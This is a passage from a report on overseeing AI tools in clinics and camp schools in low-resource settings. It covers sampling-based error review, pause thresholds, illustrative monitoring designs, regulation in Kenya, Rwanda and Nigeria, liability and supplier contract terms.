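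Callers should report how many people they failed to reach. Suppose they call 240 patients, reach 192 and find that 4 of those got worse, or 2%. If the other 48 got worse five times as often, the true rate would be nearly 4%. The programme can learn more about the patients it didn't reach by sending someone to visit a few of them.

Complaints are easy to collect, but they do not show how often the system errs. A woman who receives false reassurance has no reason to complain, and staff may not report problems either, as Penda's few safety reports suggest. But one complaint can help staff find many similar errors. If a clinician reports that the model misunderstood the abbreviation "FGC", staff can search the stored records for every other note that contains it.

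### Monitoring one ability across many uses

A clinic network may use the same language model to advise clinicians, answer patients' messages and write referral letters. Most monitoring schemes check each use separately. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the abilities that several uses share, such as summarising or translating. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model for three kinds of summary. Each sometimes leaves out information, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. When staff combine the reports of omissions from all three, they discover that the model leaves out information when the input is too long.

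Combining reports from several uses can reveal a problem that would look like chance in any one of them. Suppose reviewers read 100 outputs a month from each of three uses and normally find one omission in each. One month, they find three in each. Chance alone would produce three or more in a given use about 8% of the time, so someone looking at only one use wouldn't be very worried. But it would produce nine or more across all three only 0.4% of the time.

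Combining reports can also hide a problem that affects a single use. If only the referral letters get worse, the total rises from three to five, which would happen by chance 18% of the time. The programme should therefore check both the total and the separate counts. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

The proposal has not been tested in the field, and nobody has worked out how often to check or how large a change should cause alarm. Its main attraction for places with few experts is that organisations using the same model could share findings without sharing patients' records. A clinic with ten physician hours a week could then learn about errors that reviewers elsewhere had already found. This would work only if the organisations kept similar logs and their reviewers worked in the same languages.

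### Setting the trigger for a pause

A programme should decide before launch which results will make it pause the system, because it is harder to be strict once people depend on it. If wrong advice contributed to even one confirmed death, that may be enough reason to switch off that kind of advice. For less severe errors, the programme needs a numerical threshold.

Suppose reviewers read 800 random visits every four weeks and usually find four dangerous errors. If the programme pauses whenever they find ten or more, chance alone will cause a pause about once in nine years. If the error rate triples, the programme has a 76% chance of pausing within the first four weeks, compared with 28% if the rate only doubles. A lower trigger would catch more real problems but cause more false alarms.

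A computer can track the share of cases flagged each day without an expert's help, and a sudden change is a good reason to rerun the test cases. PATH's *AI and Public Health* (2026) describes tools that flagged every case as high-risk, leaving community health workers overwhelmed and without a clear next step.

The clinic must also be able to work without the system. Kellogg and colleagues warn that health workers may lose skills they no longer use, which would make it hard to take a failing model offline. They recommend regular practice without AI.

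The two designs that follow are illustrations. The staffing, workloads and error rates are assumptions, and nobody has tested either design.

### Illustration: a clinic network

A network of clinics handles 26,000 visits a month, or about 6,000 a week. An AI program reads the clinical officers' notes and raises an alert when it detects a problem. It raises no alert in 5,000 of the weekly visits. The network has ten physician hours a week, a part-time nurse reviewer and a full-time caller with no clinical training.

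The nurse reads 300 visits a week. Of these, 200 are a random sample of visits without an alert, 50 are extra no-alert visits by newborns and pregnant women, and 50 had an alert. She marks any that she thinks put the patient in danger.

| Who | Weekly task | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Reads 300 visits with the AI's output hidden | 15 |
| Physician | Judges about 40 disagreements, at six minutes each | 4 |
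| Physician | Reads 40 random visits on which the nurse and the AI agreed | 2 |
| Physician | Reviews complaints and about five patients whose treatment failed | 2 |
| Physician | Reviews changed test cases after an update, or otherwise coaches clinicians | 2 |
| Caller | Phones 240 random patients twice, at five minutes a call | 40 |

Each clinic's computer locally stores the notes from before and after the advice, the advice itself, the model's version number and whether the clinician opened the alert. It uploads these when the connection returns. It also records which visits took place while the AI was unavailable, so that reviewers don't assume a missing alert means the AI found no problem.

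The network switches off a type of advice, such as children's doses, as soon as a physician confirms that it contributed to a death or a life-threatening injury. It pauses the whole program if reviewers confirm ten or more dangerous errors in a four-week sample of 800 random visits without an alert. This threshold assumes that the usual number is four. The network rejects any new version that fails any of the 30 test cases the physicians consider essential. If the share of visits with an alert falls by a quarter for two days, staff rerun the test cases before deciding whether to pause.

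This monitoring design would miss some harms. If the program endangered one patient in 10,000, it would endanger two or three a month. The nurse reads 5% of visits, so she would see such a case about once every eight months, and one case would not reveal a pattern. The callers would miss patients without phones, who may well be poorer and sicker. Nobody would detect an examination that a clinician recorded but never did, or a mistake that the nurse, the physician and the model all made. The network could compare its smallest clinics only after many months, because a clinic with 50 visits a week would contribute two or three to the nurse's sample each week.

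### Illustration: a camp school

A camp school has 400 pupils, several facilitators and no mathematics teacher. Pupils use an AI mathematics tutor that runs offline on tablets, and the school connects to the internet once a week. An aid agency pays a mathematics teacher in another city, who reads the pupils' language, for two hours a week.

| Who | Task | When |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Uploads the records and checks that every tablet is included | Weekly |
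| Remote teacher | Reads 20 random exchanges and 20 on questions many pupils failed | Weekly |
| Facilitators | Give a ten-question paper test without tablets and mark it with a key | Every three weeks |
| Coordinator | Tries each update on one tablet with 50 test answers, some of them wrong | Before installing it |
| Child protection worker | Reads messages the software has flagged, on a computer at the school | Every school day |

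The key says whether the tutor should accept each answer, so the coordinator needs no mathematics to test an update.

For each topic, half the classes use the tutor and half use the textbook, and the groups swap with each new topic. If scores vary as much as in the Turkish experiment, comparing 200 pupils with 200 others can reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points. The loss in Turkey was 5.4 points, so the school would need to combine several topics to detect a loss that small.

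The tablets store each exchange offline with the time, the version number and a code for the pupil. If pupils have 8,000 exchanges a week of about 500 characters each, the weekly upload is only about four megabytes. A locked list at the school links the codes to names, so the remote teacher can report a problem without knowing who the child is. Facilitators record attendance on paper, and comparing it with the logs would reveal a class that had stopped using its tablets.

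**Trigger for a pause.** The coordinator does not install an update that accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one. If the remote teacher finds two wrong explanations of the same topic, the school teaches that topic from the textbook until the developer fixes it. The school stops using the tutor altogether if pupils who used it score at least 5 points lower than the others on two topics in a row. This would rarely happen by chance, but a loss as large as the one in Turkey would trigger the pause after the first two topics only about a third of the time. If no records arrive for two weeks, the agency sends someone to the school.

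This design would miss some harms. In a 12-week term, the teacher reads 240 random exchanges. Even if all of them were correct, the true error rate could still be 1.25%, or 100 wrong replies a week. The tests would not show whether pupils write less well because they spend less time with a pencil, or what happened to children who left the camp. The protection worker sees only the messages that the software flags. If a child describes abuse in words that the software misses, only the remote teacher could find the message, and only by chance, because the teacher reads one exchange in 200.

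## Who can stop the system, and whether weaker oversight is acceptable

A rule to pause the system after ten dangerous errors is useful only if someone has the power to order the pause and is willing to do so.

| Who | What they can stop | What may prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline worker | The advice for the patient or class in front of her | She may not know that the advice is wrong |
| Employer, such as a clinic chain or aid agency | The program at all its sites | It chose the program and may have praised it in public |
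| Ministry | Use in public clinics and schools | It may get no reports of errors |
| Medical regulator | Sale and use throughout the country | The program may not count as a medical device |
| Funder | Money for the next stage | It hears about problems mainly from the people it funds |
| Model supplier | The model, for every customer at once | It has no contact with patients or pupils |

The employer can usually act fastest. Penda's record system could turn AI Consult on or off for each clinical officer, but such switches can fail. During the trial, a configuration error gave the program to some clinicians in the comparison group. Agweyu and colleagues attribute 45 protocol violations to this error, which staff soon corrected. Clinics should test in advance whether they can turn off such a program if its advice proves dangerous.

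An employer may also be slow to admit that a program it chose is harming people, so someone outside the organisation needs the power to overrule the employer. In medicine, that is normally the regulator.

### A program outside the regulator's remit

Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The decision is surprising because the *Pharmacy and Poisons Act* (Kenya Law) defines medical devices to include software intended for diagnosing or treating disease. Agweyu and colleagues do not give the board's reasons, but the board may have seen AI Consult as only an aid to clinicians, who still make the decisions. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2025), explicitly counts AI that recommends diagnoses or treatments to health professionals as a medical device.

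The ruling had the odd result that studying the program took more permission than using it. To run the trial, the researchers needed research approvals from an ethics committee, two counties and the national science commission. Penda had already been using the program with patients for more than a year, and could apparently continue after the trial without approval from any of these bodies.

### Kenya, Rwanda and Nigeria in 2026

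Kenya's rules are changing, but it is unclear how far along the change is. In April 2026, the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026) reported that the board had published a guideline on medical software. A few days earlier, *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) had described it as a draft, and in May, *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the board was still drafting it.

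According to Ngugi, the software covered includes AI that helps clinicians make decisions, so the board would probably have authority over AI Consult this time. Developers would have to prove that their software is safe before selling it, monitor it afterwards and send the board annual updates.

The board's head of medical devices told The Star that developers must show the data they collect will stay in Kenya and not go to third parties. Penda sends visit details to OpenAI's model. If the board decides the rule covers those details, Kenyan clinics could use only models that run inside the country.

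Kenya looks unlikely to pass a broader law soon. The Artificial Intelligence Bill would have classed AI in health care and education as high risk, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). A new commissioner could have investigated complaints, inspected systems and issued enforcement notices. A Senate committee rejected the bill in October, finding the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. The committee wants legislation to wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*.

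Rwanda has more detailed rules. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) gives an effective date of 11 December 2025, although its signature lines are blank. Developers must report serious adverse events within ten days, keep a version history and set out in advance when they will revert to an earlier version. They need approval before changing the clinical algorithm, and the regulator can suspend or cancel a registration.

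How strictly Rwanda regulates a product depends partly on how the developer describes it. For critical conditions, software that treats or diagnoses is in category IV, the highest, while software that only informs a clinician is in category II. Developers of software that uses machine learning must report on its stability every quarter if it is in category IV and every six months if it is in category II. But a community health worker who cannot judge the advice may follow it as if it were a diagnosis, so the category II product could be just as dangerous.

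Rwanda's regulator allows itself nine months to process a new application. If approving a change of model took nearly as long, the supplier might retire the old model while a clinic was still waiting for permission to use the new one.

*Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) in Nigeria* (2024) forbids the use of unregistered medical software and lets the regulator, NAFDAC, suspend or revoke a certificate. It has no section on monitoring after registration, so NAFDAC might never learn that it had a reason to do so. New regulations that include incident reporting and recalls were still in draft in February 2026, according to Mondaq (2026). In *NAFDAC Regulation of AI-Powered Medical Devices in Nigeria*, Ahanwa (2026) argues that the agency has no framework designed for AI's particular risks.

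Since 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) has urged governments to require independent audits of large AI models after release, when health systems use them widely. It wants auditors to publish results broken down by user group, such as age or disability. Such audits would fill much of the gap in Nigeria's guideline, but WHO can only recommend them.

### Schools and camps

Medical regulators have no authority over a mathematics tutor. An education ministry can withdraw one from state schools, but in a camp the decision often falls to the aid agency that runs the school. UNICEF's guidance on AI and children is not legally binding. Many aid agencies have also adopted the Core Humanitarian Standard, which commits them to let people report concerns safely and to address those concerns. A mother could report a tutor this way if she knew that it was teaching her child wrongly.

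She would have little hope of taking the matter to court. UN agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts, and few refugees could afford to sue a private charity.

### Must a qualified person be able to overrule the system?

The rejected Kenyan bill would have required that a qualified person be able to override a system's critical decisions. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires that trained and competent people be able to oversee high-risk systems and disregard or reverse their outputs. This requirement will apply to medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest.

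Some legal scholars argue that such a requirement is impractical where AI fills in for missing experts. If only a doctor counts as qualified and the district has no doctor, obeying the law means going without the AI. They point out that the right to health includes access to care as well as its quality. They propose that the state test and certify each system before anyone uses it, so that responsibility for oversight moves from the nurse to a public institution.

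National certification would use scarce experts efficiently, because one review would serve every clinic in the country. But it depends heavily on regulators, and Kenya's regulator decided that Penda's program was outside its authority. A certificate also applies only to the version the regulator tested, and an update can make software miss far more patients at the same threshold, as one CAD4TB update did.

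Abulibdeh and colleagues object to human review for a different reason, which is that it reassures people without protecting them (Lancet Viewpoint, summarised in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). They are especially concerned about people who face several disadvantages at once, because a single reviewer is unlikely to notice a pattern of harm to them. If older women who type in Roman letters send 1% of a service's messages, an auditor reading 300 at random would see about three of their messages, too few to reveal that the service was failing half of these women.

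One proposal would give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems and make the organisations that design and deploy them liable. A committee of patients could notice that nurses never phone back, and parents could notice that children who finish the tablet lessons still cannot read. Neither group could recognise a wrong dose, so both would need auditors to explain audit findings in plain language.

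Both sides think it unrealistic to expect constant expert review where clinicians are scarce, and Abulibdeh and colleagues add that relying on it is "possibly risk-enhancing". Both also want institutions, rather than individual clinicians, to carry more of the responsibility. They differ mainly on whom to trust, with one side relying on the state and the other wanting communities to have a veto. Under either proposal, somebody still has to read a sample of outputs after launch.

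### Is any help better than none?

People often defend weaker oversight by saying that imperfect help is better than no help. The argument needs four premises:

1. Without the AI, people would get no help.
2. The AI does them more good than harm.
3. It does not take the place of something better.
4. They are free to refuse it.

Without AI, Penda's patients would still have seen a clinical officer, and most sick children in the tablet studies would have seen a nurse with a booklet. The assumption that people would otherwise have no help is closer to the truth for an Afghan girl with no school, or a Sudanese volunteer with a wounded man and no doctor. These cases also have the least evidence, because researchers have mostly tested AI in places where people already had some help.

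Even where the alternative is no advice at all, a system can do more harm than good, because bad advice can persuade people not to seek care. Suppose 100 women have a dangerous symptom, and 60 of them would go to hospital if they had nobody to ask. A message service tells some of them to go, and 90% of those do. It wrongly reassures the rest, and only 20% of those go.

| Share of emergencies the service catches | Women who go to hospital |
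|---|---|
| No service | 60 |
| 40% | 48 |
| 57% | 60 |
| 81% | 77 |

With these invented reactions, the service helps only if it catches more than 57% of emergencies. Noora's old software caught 56.5% in its test and the new software 81%, so if no nurse had been reading the messages, the old version would have been no better than having no service. An organisation that has not measured the share of emergencies its service catches cannot know whether the service helps.

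Nobody has properly measured how well most of these systems work. AI Consult is among the best studied, and its trial's best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. That is a respectable case for using it, especially since clinicians often err without it. But this result doesn't help us judge a chatbot for refugees that has no published error rate.

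AI Consult's model costs about four cents a visit, or $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 visits, so its cost is unlikely to stop anyone from hiring doctors. A greater danger is that officials will consider a clinic adequately staffed because it has the program. Clinicians could also lose skills. The trial was too short to show either effect.

The low price also makes it harder to argue that oversight costs too much. Another four cents a visit would fund about 1,700 expert assessments a year at the fee the Rwandan researchers paid.

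**Freedom to refuse.** Patients in the Penda trial gave written consent after staff told them that AI would assist the clinicians. In ordinary use, a patient may never find out, because the program appears only on the clinician's screen. The clinician can tell her in one sentence, and can treat her without the program if she objects. A child whose only lessons are on a tablet has much less freedom to refuse, because refusing would leave the child without lessons.

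The argument for weaker oversight is strong for the few people who have no alternative, if somebody has tested the system, but weak as a general excuse. Clinics that already have a nurse or clinical officer should compare the AI with what that person does alone.

### Delay and double standards

If the system works, waiting for better evidence also leads to deaths. If a tool prevents one death in every 10,000 visits, a nine-month wait for registration in a network the size of Penda would result in about 30 preventable deaths. Two weeks of testing, enough for a physician to read 300 answers, would result in one or two. But if the tool instead causes one death in every 10,000 visits, launching it nine months early would kill about 30 people. A trial of Penda's size would be too small to distinguish between the two cases.

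This favours short tests and gradual launches. A network can start with a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, as Penda did, so that some patients benefit early and the rest provide a comparison. The Kenyan surgeon Okumu (2026) takes a similar view in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. He thinks AI could help reduce preventable deaths, but warns against "premature celebration".

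Another objection is that poor patients and refugees would get software on terms that rich countries would reject. Some differences are reasonable. For example, software that reads X-rays offers more to a clinic with no radiologist than to a hospital with several. But a programme that is short of doctors should still record which version it used, answer complaints and investigate deaths, since most of this work needs few doctors. Refugees arguably need these protections more than most patients, because they usually cannot vote and may have no other clinic to go to.

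### When a clinical officer follows bad advice

In the Penda trial, clinical officers kept full responsibility for treating their patients. If one of them followed an alert and prescribed a drug that harmed the patient, a Kenyan court would presumably ask, as in other negligence cases, whether a reasonable clinical officer would have prescribed it. The fact that the computer suggested the drug might not be much of a defence.

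A clinician may be in more trouble if she ignores an alert that turns out to be right, because the warning will be in the log. So it may be safest for her to comply even when she has doubts, in which case she is no longer checking the program. An employer can reduce this pressure by promising not to discipline clinicians who disagree with the program and record a sensible reason.

Dividing liability according to what each party controls would be fairer. The clinician would answer for mistakes that someone with her training should have caught, the employer for her workload, her training and how the alerts work, and the developer for the timing of software changes. Kenya's bill would have gone some way towards this, with a fine of up to five million shillings (about $38,000) or up to two years in prison for deploying a high-risk system without the required risk assessment. But a fine does not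 compensate the patient, so a programme should also have insurance that covers harm from AI advice.

Patients also need somewhere to complain. Rwanda's guideline gives developers 15 days to report a safety-related complaint, but patients who complain at all will complain to the clinic, so the clinic has to know that the AI was involved and pass the complaint on to the developer.

### What a supplier contract should fix

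Where the law sets no requirements, a contract may be the only way to impose any on a supplier. The periods in this table are suggestions.

| Subject | What to require |
|---|---|
| Model changes | Sixty days' notice, with the old and new versions both available for testing |
| Logs | The programme keeps every input, output and version number, and may show them to auditors and regulators |
| Incidents | The supplier reports dangerous errors found by any of its customers within five days |
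| Stopping | The programme can turn off the system, or one type of advice, without the supplier's help |
| Leaving | Six months' notice before the service ends, and all records in a format that other software can read |

Sixty days would give a physician time to compare the two versions on the programme's test cases. The five-day rule would leave a Rwandan clinic time to investigate before the ten-day deadline for reporting a serious event.

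A notice period gives little protection if the supplier goes bankrupt, as Babyl's parent company did, so the programme should also keep its own copy of the records.

Many programmes buy from a small company that rents its model from a larger one, so a school's contract with the tutoring company cannot bind the model's developer. The school should at least require the company to pass on any notice it receives from the developer and to test a replacement model before switching to it.

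A single clinic will struggle to get any of these terms from a large AI company, which can insist on its standard contract. A ministry, or several aid agencies buying together, would have a better chance. Alternatively, the programme can download a model and run it itself. No supplier can then change or withdraw the model without warning, but the programme has to pay for the computers and find someone who can fix them.
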